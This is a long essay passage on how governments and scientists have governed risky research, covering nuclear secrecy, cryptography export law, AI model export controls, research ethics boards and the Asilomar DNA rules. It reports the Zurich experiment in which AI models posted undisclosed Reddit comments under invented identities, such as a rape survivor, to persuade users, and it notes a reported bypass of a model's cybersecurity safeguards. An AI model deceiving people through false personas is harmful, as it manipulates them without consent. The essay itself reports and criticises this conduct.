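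This was one small team, and outsiders cannot check the design. The physicists also never had to obtain the nuclear material or manufacture anything. Still, the result shows that by the mid-1960s states could not rely on secrecy to keep a basic design from a determined government. According to *Nth Country Experiment* on Kris Yotam's wiki, basic design questions have seldom held up weapons programmes since the first ones. Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium has been much harder, and it requires facilities that inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for.

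Secrecy about design may still be worth having. A hydrogen bomb is harder to design than the fission bomb in the experiment, and a state that has to rediscover details will spend time and make mistakes. But secrecy could only supplement the control of materials.

### Cryptography and the NSA

Cryptographers had no such second barrier. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, employed most of the country's experts. Then academics began to publish, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon followed with a practical cipher based on related ideas.

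In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the professional society that published some of this work. He warned that the export rules for weapons covered cryptography, so publishing or presenting a paper without a licence might break the law. Reporters at *Science* found out that Meyer worked for the NSA. Hellman took legal advice, and his group went ahead with its presentations that autumn without anyone being prosecuted.

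The NSA then tried other methods. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes two letters that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, sent in the summer of 1980 to the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, about grant proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the MIT cipher's inventors. The NSA had concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men approach the NSA about funding instead. This would have used funding to restrict the content of research when researchers were choosing their questions.

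The NSA also sought a law to limit publication, but Congress did not pass one. According to The Encryption Compendium, the agency settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication. It could ask for changes but not compel them. The review was formally a procedure, but the NSA's objections were about what a paper revealed. The system gave the agency early notice of new work and avoided a court case it might have lost. Its weakness, as in 1939, was that an author who disagreed could still publish.

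Opponents also disputed what security required. A 1981 study for the Commerce Department, published by NTIA, its telecommunications agency, argued that weak civilian communications might be a growing threat to national security. It also noted that non-military cryptography had kept advancing despite the restrictions. Banks and companies needed good ciphers, and suppressing the research would have left them exposed, whereas knowledge of bomb design offers the public no comparable protection.

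The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined public cryptography, restricted data and secret patents in one report. In all three cases, the government claimed power over information that private citizens had produced.

### The exemption for fundamental research

Other fields had similar disputes. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) explains that the export rules covered technical data as well as goods, and that the government had used them to restrict papers at scientific meetings in the United States, on the grounds that a foreigner in the audience might carry the information abroad.

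President Reagan limited such restrictions in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, agencies are to control it by classifying it, and to decide whether to do so before they award the money.

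Under the directive, officials may classify a project, with the expense and formality that involves, or leave it open, but they should not impose informal controls on open research. The directive does not override statutes, so the "born secret" rule and the export laws still apply. The export regulations similarly exempt information that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

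NSDD-189 works less well for research whose dangers become clear only at the end, because the agency has to decide whether to classify the work before awarding the grant.

### Bernstein and the export of source code

The export rules still threatened cryptographers who wanted to publish working software. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted a cipher called Snuffle to the State Department. He had described it in an academic paper and in source code. Officials classified it as a munition, so he needed a licence to export it, and posting it on the internet counted as export.

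Bernstein sued. A district court held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton then moved regulation of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose new rules were much the same. They allowed people to export code in a printed book but required a licence for the same code on a disk, although the printed code could be typed or scanned into a computer.

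In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that the rules in effect required a licence before publication. The majority regarded source code as a language in which cryptographers express ideas, and objected to officials' wide discretion to refuse a licence. According to Internet Library, the dissent argued that source code is mainly a tool for operating computers, so exporting it is more like supplying equipment than giving a lecture. Judge Bright joined the majority but saw merit in this argument and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

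*Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* is often cited for a principle that it did not establish as binding law. According to IT Law Wiki's article on the case, the appeals court withdrew its 1999 opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules on published source code in early 2000, before any rehearing. It had reasons to relax them whether or not it expected to lose in court, because good encryption software was by then widely available abroad and American companies were losing sales.

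### Why the outcomes differed

Governments can guard the scarce plutonium or uranium that a bomb needs, so a leaked design is dangerous mainly when someone can also obtain the material. Using a cipher takes only knowledge of the method and a computer, so once a method is public, anyone can use it at almost no cost. A government that wants to keep it from foreign users has to suppress the knowledge itself. The government therefore relied more on secrecy in cryptography, where it was also harder to maintain.

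The physical difference explains a good deal, but perhaps not everything. Congress had passed a statute for atomic information but would not pass one for cryptography. The government had paid for nearly all the early work on bombs and employed the people who did it, whereas Diffie and Hellman were outside its control. Encryption also had millions of potential customers. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. The government lost its argument with *The Progressive* when newspapers repeated the information, much as it lost its hold on ciphers, but the material for a bomb remained hard to get.

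AI has features of both nuclear weapons and cryptography. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which a government can track somewhat as it tracks nuclear material. The finished weights are a file that people can copy, like a cipher program.

### Export controls on AI models

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials hoped to keep advanced models from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

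The rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that BIS believed no existing model met the conditions but expected some to soon. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and for most destinations BIS would refuse by default. An exception allowed companies based in the United States and certain allied countries to export their own closed models to most places. The rule also applied to some transfers outside the United States. In an example from Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that trains a model in China on chips subject to American controls would need an American licence to transfer the weights to another company in China.

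The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful open model, so each larger open release would free more closed models from control. Exempting published weights followed the usual principle that export law does not cover published information, and it avoided a repeat of *Bernstein*. But the rule protected developers' secrets without stopping developers from publishing them, so a company might need a licence to send a frontier model to one foreign customer but not to release the same model to the whole world.

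The rule did not last long enough to show whether it worked. Chip companies and trade groups attacked it, and in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. BIS made the announcement in a press release, and the rule remained in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the government's auditors whether the press release itself counted as a rule.

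In June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to restrict two AI models. A Commerce Department letter required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable's use for some cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

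A second letter on 26 June allowed access for "certain trusted partners", and the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The first letter worked as a content rule, but the terms of Fable's return were closer to a procedure rule. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations, so other developers could not read the order to learn what standard they would have to meet.

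BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in a new regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026. The regulation states that the old rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The old rule's control on weights appears to have been rescinded too. The new regulation covers hardware, and requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will supply companies based in China and other restricted countries with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It also lets BIS impose licence requirements by notifying individual companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

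As of late November 2026, the United States had no general export control on model weights, but the June letter had shown that it could restrict a particular model at short notice. Its standing rules mainly covered chips, the nearest equivalent in AI to fissionable material.

### The claim about classifying AI mathematics

In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had said, in meetings in May of that year, that the government could classify the mathematics behind AI if it had to. By his account, he objected that the government could not restrict mathematics that was already public. The officials replied that it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, and that those areas had then stopped developing. Andreessen called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", and TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very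 scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that they influenced his decision to endorse Donald Trump.

The claim rests on Andreessen's recollection, and no official is known to have confirmed it. He had a financial interest in opposing regulation and told the story while explaining a political choice. These are reasons for caution, but they do not show that he invented it. The history he attributed to the officials is wrong in one respect, because secret work on nuclear weapons continued inside government laboratories. Those laboratories later produced the hydrogen bomb, while much of nuclear physics remained open.

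A president could not impose this kind of secrecy on AI research by order alone. Executive classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so keeping mathematics discovered by private researchers secret would require a new statute like the "born secret" law. Some advocates of an AI treaty cite that law as a precedent. A new statute would raise the constitutional question that *Progressive* left open. It would also come late, as the NSA's efforts did in 1977, because the basic methods of machine learning are already in textbooks and researchers in many countries can build on them.

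## Human-subject rules, which judge the method and not the finding

After doctors abused people in the name of research, reformers took the opposite approach from nuclear secrecy by restricting how researchers may treat human subjects but not which questions they may study. An ethics board can therefore stop a study with a harmless aim if its methods are unacceptable, but it has little power to restrict a dangerous finding that researchers reach by acceptable means.

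### From Nuremberg to the Belmont Report

In August 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted 16 German doctors and officials, most of them for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. At Dachau, doctors had kept prisoners in icy water to learn how long airmen could survive in the sea. The judgment set out ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Others require that subjects be free to stop, that the risk not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that the experiment seek results unobtainable by other means. The code puts no topic off limits, so doctors may still study hypothermia if they meet these conditions.

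Many American doctors thought the code had little to do with them. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 studies he considered unethical, nearly all of them American. In one, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and some of the men developed rheumatic fever. In another, researchers injected hospital patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. Beecher objected to what the researchers had done to people, not to research on rheumatic fever or cancer.

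The Tuskegee study led Congress to turn this criticism into law. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to see how the disease developed without treatment. Its doctors misled the men about their illness and kept penicillin from them after it had become the standard treatment. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act.

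The Act created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research and directed it to identify the ethical principles that should govern such research. Its Belmont Report (1979) named three. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on people at American universities and hospitals, apply rules based on these principles.

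### The clause on long-range effects

The Commission also advised boards not to count later uses of knowledge among a study's risks. HHS (1981), the federal health department, adopted this advice in its regulations, under which a board assessing risk should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". In 1991 other federal agencies adopted the same regulations, which became known as the Common Rule, and the clause remains at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2).

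HHS gave little explanation for the clause. A few members of the public had called it unclear and asked for its removal, while a few others supported it. HHS replied that boards should consider only what might result from conducting the research, not its possible effects on public policy. The draft rules had also required boards to judge whether a study's methods suited its aims, but HHS dropped that requirement after critics said that boards lacked the expertise and might threaten academic freedom. In both cases, HHS probably did not want ethics boards to decide which research was worth doing.

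The philosopher Hausman (2007) gives a fuller defence in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, arguing that boards should consider only the risks that carrying out a study poses to its subjects. A board at one university has a narrow view of society and cannot coordinate its decisions with other boards. It reviews only research on people, although a finding from a chemistry laboratory can be just as harmful. Subjects can also consent to a risk, while the public cannot, so Hausman thinks representative institutions should decide what risks researchers may impose on the public.

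The clause produces an odd asymmetry, because a finding's value can count in favour of a study but its potential for harm cannot count against it. Boards must weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge, and Hausman notes that danger does not make knowledge less important. Some institutions read the clause more evenly. In *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits*, the University of Nevada, Reno tells boards not to count long-range effects as benefits either.

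Outcome risk is the largest omission, but the rules also include little about harm to bystanders during research. Hausman describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that had to consider transplanting a monkey's liver into a dying man. The patient had little to lose, but the operation might have introduced a new infection into the human population. The board limited itself to the patient's interests only after being assured that other people knew about the wider risk. In practice, boards commonly do consider harm to people who are not subjects, according to HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. Political experiments raise a similar problem, because a study of voters might change the result of an election. *The best laid schemes o' Mice an' Men* notes that ethics review typically focuses on the participants and not on the society around them.

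Much AI research never reaches a review board, because many universities do not class work as human-subjects research if the researchers are studying an algorithm and not the people whose data they use.

Hausman argues persuasively about who should not make these decisions, but he does not identify anyone who will make them. He accepts that the public needs protection from harmful findings and that representative institutions have not yet provided it.

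### A classifier that passed review

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could predict from a photograph whether someone was gay. They took 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people from public profiles on an American dating site, where users said whether they were looking for men or women. They used an existing face-recognition network to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then trained a simple statistical model to predict sexual orientation from those numbers.

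Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, the model correctly identified the gay man 81 per cent of the time. For women the figure was 71 per cent. Human judges were right 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women. With five pictures of each person, the model's accuracy rose to 91 and 83 per cent.

In Wang and Kosinski's sample of 1,000 men, 70 were gay. Of the 100 men whom the model ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were. A police force that arrested all 100 would have found two-thirds of the gay men in the sample, but most of the men it arrested would not be gay. The 91 per cent score does not measure how often the model would be right about men in a crowd.

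Stanford's ethics board had approved the study. Gay rights organisations condemned it as bad science and a danger to gay people, particularly in countries that punish homosexuality. The protests led the journal to re-examine the study's ethics. It focused on the use of people's photographs and went on to publish the paper. The board and the journal both examined the method, although the critics were mostly worried about the result.

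The method was open to criticism too, since the users had posted their pictures to find partners, not to train a classifier. If they had all consented, the study would not have wronged them, but the finding would have been just as useful to a persecutor. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* that methods that protect the privacy of research subjects could even enable work that later invades the privacy of others.

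Wang and Kosinski said that they had hesitated to publish, but did so to warn people about an existing threat. They had used only widely available tools, and companies and governments were already interested in reading character from faces. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that they built a weapon, but a weaker one against the charge that they advertised one, because the paper was mainly what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. A government with its own photographs needed little more than to know that the method worked.

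Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell doubted the explanation, arguing in 2018 that the model might be responding to make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle rather than the shape of the face. Their objection matters much more to the paper's claims about biology than to its danger. A secret police force could use the software without knowing why it worked, and an unreliable version would endanger heterosexual people as well.

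### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 a group at Stanford set up a second kind of board, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider the risks that the Common Rule excludes. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, does not release money from its grant competitions until the researchers have completed the review. This condition makes the review harder to ignore than a voluntary checklist. The review also takes place while researchers can still change their data, collaborators and tests, whereas a conference that asks about social effects at publication reaches them after they have made most of those choices.

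Each applicant writes a short statement about the project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, with a plan for reducing them. For instance, a team building software to keep students enrolled might see a risk that it could concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could respond by recruiting a specialist in inclusive education and testing whether the software works for different groups. The institute first judges the scientific merit of all the proposals and sends only those it wants to fund to a panel drawn from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology. The panel comments on the statements, and the researchers reply in writing. This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel may advise against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

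The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for at least one further round of discussion on all the large grants and 29 per cent of the small ones. In a later survey, 58 per cent of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to use it again. Stanford University gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 37 to 77 per cent for the first figure and 87 to 100 per cent for the second, which imply only about 26 replies. The respondents also depended on the institute for funding, which may have made their answers more favourable.

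By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. These figures reflect what reviewers and applicants worried about and don't measure how much harm the process prevented, which would be very difficult to do.

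One project tested how the process handles a serious risk from what research produces. A team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and recognised that someone could use it to design poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this insufficient. The team then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. In response, the panel began work on a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The panel had identified the danger early, but neither the panel nor the team had a ready way to remove it.

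The review is therefore a rule about procedure that sometimes leads to a judgement about content. Most of its advice concerns how to carry out a project, but if no feasible precaution is enough, the panel can tell the funder that the risks outweigh the benefits. Hausman's objection to ordinary ethics boards applies then, because a few professors at one university are judging a risk to everyone. The panel also reviews only projects seeking funding from participating programmes, so a researcher with other funding can avoid it.

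### The Reddit persuasion experiment

In a University of Zurich study, by contrast, the finding was fairly harmless but the method was unacceptable. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum forbids undisclosed AI-written comments, and nobody there had agreed to take part. In some comments the models took on invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To personalise some replies, another model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers also falsely told one model that the users had given informed consent.

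A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the project exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify it better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to the forum's moderators, the team later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. American rules treat such a change differently. The regulations HHS issued in 1981 already required boards to approve changes affecting subjects before researchers made them. Initial approval still gives a board little information about what happens later. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue for a further review after the research, partly because researchers can come to treat initial approval as a formality.

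The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The team defended the deception by arguing that disclosure would have spoiled the test, and said its members had read every comment before posting it. Reddit threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first opposed suppressing the results, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

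### Whether to use findings obtained wrongly

Beecher wrote in 1966 that an experiment "is ethical or not at its inception", so a valuable result cannot excuse it afterwards. He thought journals should refuse data that researchers had obtained improperly. Medicine would lose some knowledge, he reasoned, but fewer people would run such experiments if they knew they could never publish the results. He acknowledged the contrary view, that data that subjects had suffered so much to provide should not go to waste and that journals should print them with stern criticism. Most of the academics Kempner and colleagues interviewed agreed with Beecher that journals should reject such papers.

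The Dachau hypothermia experiments are the hardest example. In the 1980s the American physiologist Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia, wanted to use the Nazi results because they might help save people from freezing and no ethical researcher could repeat the work. Opponents thought that citing the experiments would make them respectable. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger examined the surviving records and concluded that the results were unreliable because the work was badly conducted and showed signs of fabrication. His review removed much of the practical reason for using the results, but it could not settle what doctors should do with sound data from an atrocity.

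The Zurich experiment was a far smaller wrong, but the case for its results was also weaker. The draft paper claimed that AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. But the researchers had not randomly assigned users to human or AI replies, so the comparison is rough, and they could not be sure that everyone they persuaded was human. Other teams could also study the question properly. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum without showing AI replies to the forum's users. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had volunteers debate either a person or GPT-4, and reported in 2025 that the model was often more persuasive than human debaters when given some facts about its opponent. The Zurich study therefore probably would not have met the Nuremberg Code's condition that the results be unobtainable by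 other means.

Withholding the paper was probably right on these grounds. The moderators, who spoke for the people the team had deceived, asked for it, and publication would have rewarded a method that the university wanted to discourage. Other scientists lost the chance to check the full study, but the loss was modest because the main figures had already circulated in the draft and the public had the warning. The argument for releasing at least the warning would have been much stronger if the experiment had revealed an urgent threat that could not have been found with consenting volunteers.

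## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

Ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study. The recombinant DNA experiments of the mid-1970s had no human subjects, but they might have released a harmful organism that endangered people outside the laboratory. Biologists responded with rules that let most of the work go ahead and required stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier.

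### The 1974 moratorium

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces some of the first alarm to experiments that two graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Researchers copied recombinant DNA by putting it into the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a gene added in a laboratory might spread widely.

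In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile work might suffer. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

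Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard's appeal to nuclear physicists in 1939 had failed when one laboratory refused. Berg's group asked for less than Szilard had, since researchers could still publish everything they found, most experiments could continue, and the planned meeting gave the pause a likely end.

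### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter but now saw no danger, heckled that the participants could not even measure the risks (Cobb 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). The others largely accepted that their estimates would be guesses at first. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Precautions would start strict and change as knowledge improved.

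An NIH committee spent more than a year turning the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than the recommendations. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that every permitted experiment had to meet one requirement for the laboratory and another for the organism.

Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 meant standard good practice in microbiology. P2 and P3 added equipment such as safety cabinets and laboratories kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building to keep air from leaking out. P4 required an isolated facility with the greatest possible protection.

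Biological containment relied on organisms that would die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that seldom settles in the human gut, and carriers for the foreign DNA that were unlikely to pass to other bacteria. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the carrier further, for example by making the bacterium sensitive to bile. They also had to show in laboratory tests that the foreign DNA would almost never survive outside the lab. EK3 required tests in animals as well.

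Suppose a researcher in 1976 wanted to isolate a gene from a chicken. She could cut up all the bird's DNA, join the fragments to carriers and put them into *E. coli*, which was called a shotgun experiment. The guidelines required P3 and EK2 for this because nobody knew what every fragment would do. If she first purified the fragment she wanted until it made up at least 99 per cent of the DNA in her sample, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, she could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she started with the shotgun experiment, she could continue at P2 with EK1 once she had picked out the bacteria that carried her gene, characterised them thoroughly and gathered enough evidence that they were harmless.

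The same experiment with primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because primate DNA was more likely to contain viruses or genes that could affect people. In January 1977 no EK3 system existed, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the work. The required containment level depended on the source of the DNA and on how much the researcher knew about it. Researchers who learned more about the DNA could work under lighter rules, which gave them a practical reason to investigate the hazard.

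She also had to include an estimate of the hazard in her grant application, which NIH's scientific reviewers would check. A committee at her institution could certify that its facilities were adequate. The guidelines also allowed an experiment only if conventional methods could not provide the same knowledge or benefit, a condition close to one in the Nuremberg Code.

### Experiments that no laboratory could do

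The guidelines prohibited six classes of work. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and some tumour viruses, or deliberately insert genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum. They could not make plant diseases more virulent or able to infect new species. They could not give microbes drug resistance that those microbes were not known to acquire naturally, if this might make a treatment ineffective. They could not release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. They also could not grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, although the committee could make exceptions to this limit.

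The limit on volume and the ban on release were mainly about how researchers worked. The other four were content rules, because a team could not make a banned experiment acceptable by moving to a better laboratory. They were still justified by the risk of an accident. Singer reports that P4 facilities and weakened bacteria could arguably have contained these organisms, but that the possible damage if containment failed was too great. NIH also presented the bans as deferrals that would last only until researchers knew more. British guidelines from the same year did not specifically prohibit any experiment.

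### What the conference left out

The Asilomar organisers excluded biological weapons, which many people thought a new international treaty had dealt with. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The conference also did not consider human genetic engineering, an omission that Sinsheimer criticised that year, according to Inf'OGM (2025). The public often connected recombinant DNA with human genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that associated recombinant DNA with altering people to prevent disease or to create "armies of obedient slaves".

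Critics thought the choice of agenda had largely determined the outcome. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues that the biologists turned genetic engineering into a technical problem that only they could credibly discuss, and accepted some restrictions mainly to avoid stricter ones from outside. It draws a parallel with AI, where an expert group advising the European Commission removed "red lines", or absolute limits, from its recommendations.

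Self-interested people can write good safety rules, so the charge about motives is a weak objection to the guidelines. Their narrow scope is a more serious problem. Containment does not prevent the deliberate use of what researchers make, and a weapons laboratory could follow every precaution, since it would also want to keep a pathogen contained until the military was ready to use it. But the participants had only four days, and they would probably have agreed on very little if they had also tried to settle germ warfare and the future of human heredity. The narrow agenda was defensible as long as nobody assumed that an agreement about accidents also covered those subjects.

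### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed a right for residents to help decide what happened in nearby laboratories. Nobody at Asilomar had suggested this. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how Harvard used a newspaper's classified section to announce a meeting about a planned P3 laboratory, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the project from a magazine-style cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard" and called public hearings.

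Vellucci asked whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. He also worried about what scientists might pour into the sewers. Activists from Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

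In January 1977, the board set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering and proposed extra safety measures, including health monitoring for researchers, although it could have recommended a ban. The council's ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory in the city and prohibited any work that needed P4 containment. The board, whose members were mostly non-scientists, chose much the same kind of rule as the biologists, with wider safety margins.

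The ordinance disrupted some scientists' work. David Baltimore complained to MIT that the city forbade research that NIH allowed. While Harvard's laboratory was under construction, some of its scientists had to borrow space elsewhere, and Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre.

Biotechnology companies later found advantages in local rules. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already debated recombinant DNA research, while neighbouring cities might still impose new restrictions. The Genetics Institute gave up on a site in Somerville, which had no ordinance, after 200 residents came to discuss the plan and the city considered a ban. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had regulated recombinant DNA. The companies' choices suggest that a company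 may prefer a known restriction to the risk of a sudden ban, but they do not show that strict rules attract business, because the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

### How NIH relaxed the rules

Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough infection specialists, who knew how unlikely it was that anyone could turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977, a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new evidence on the bacteria used as hosts.

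NIH had promised frequent revisions but had not set up a procedure for making them, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years. Opponents of the research filed two lawsuits in May 1977. One sought to stop all recombinant DNA work, and the other tried to block a study that would have measured some of the risks. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none passed. Fredrickson was defending his own agency, so his complaints about its opponents call for some caution, but he also blamed NIH for providing no way to make even minor changes.

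The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and included a procedure for further changes that could eventually abolish the rules. The government also appointed more members of the public to the advisory committee.

### Why the rules worked

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers Asilomar as an example for AI policy and cites Berg, who wrote in 2008 that scientists had done countless experiments in 33 years without a reported incident. The record shows that the precautions did not stop the field from flourishing. It is much weaker evidence that they prevented a disaster, because most of the experiments were probably safer than people had feared in 1974. The rules' clearer success was that scientists broadly followed them while the risk was unknown, and NIH could relax them afterwards.

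Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and many of the field's leaders had signed the letter. Even so, Fredrickson recalls that the voluntary agreements were losing influence over scientists by the spring of 1976. NIH then had a stronger way to persuade them, because it paid for most of the affected research. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), NIH's guidelines were not law and at first covered only the work it supported, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and could enforce them on the researchers they funded. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

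This kind of rule also suited the hazard, because scientists feared a living organism that they could seal in a laboratory and weaken genetically. For most experiments, the published results posed no similar danger. Secrecy rules for bomb design and ciphers had to contain information, which is far harder. Finally, researchers had reason to accept strict rules at the start because they expected the rules to loosen once there was evidence of safety, although the delay until 1979 severely tested their patience. Frontier AI developers have no comparable shared funder, and it is less clear that they can contain what they make.

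### The 2025 anniversary meeting

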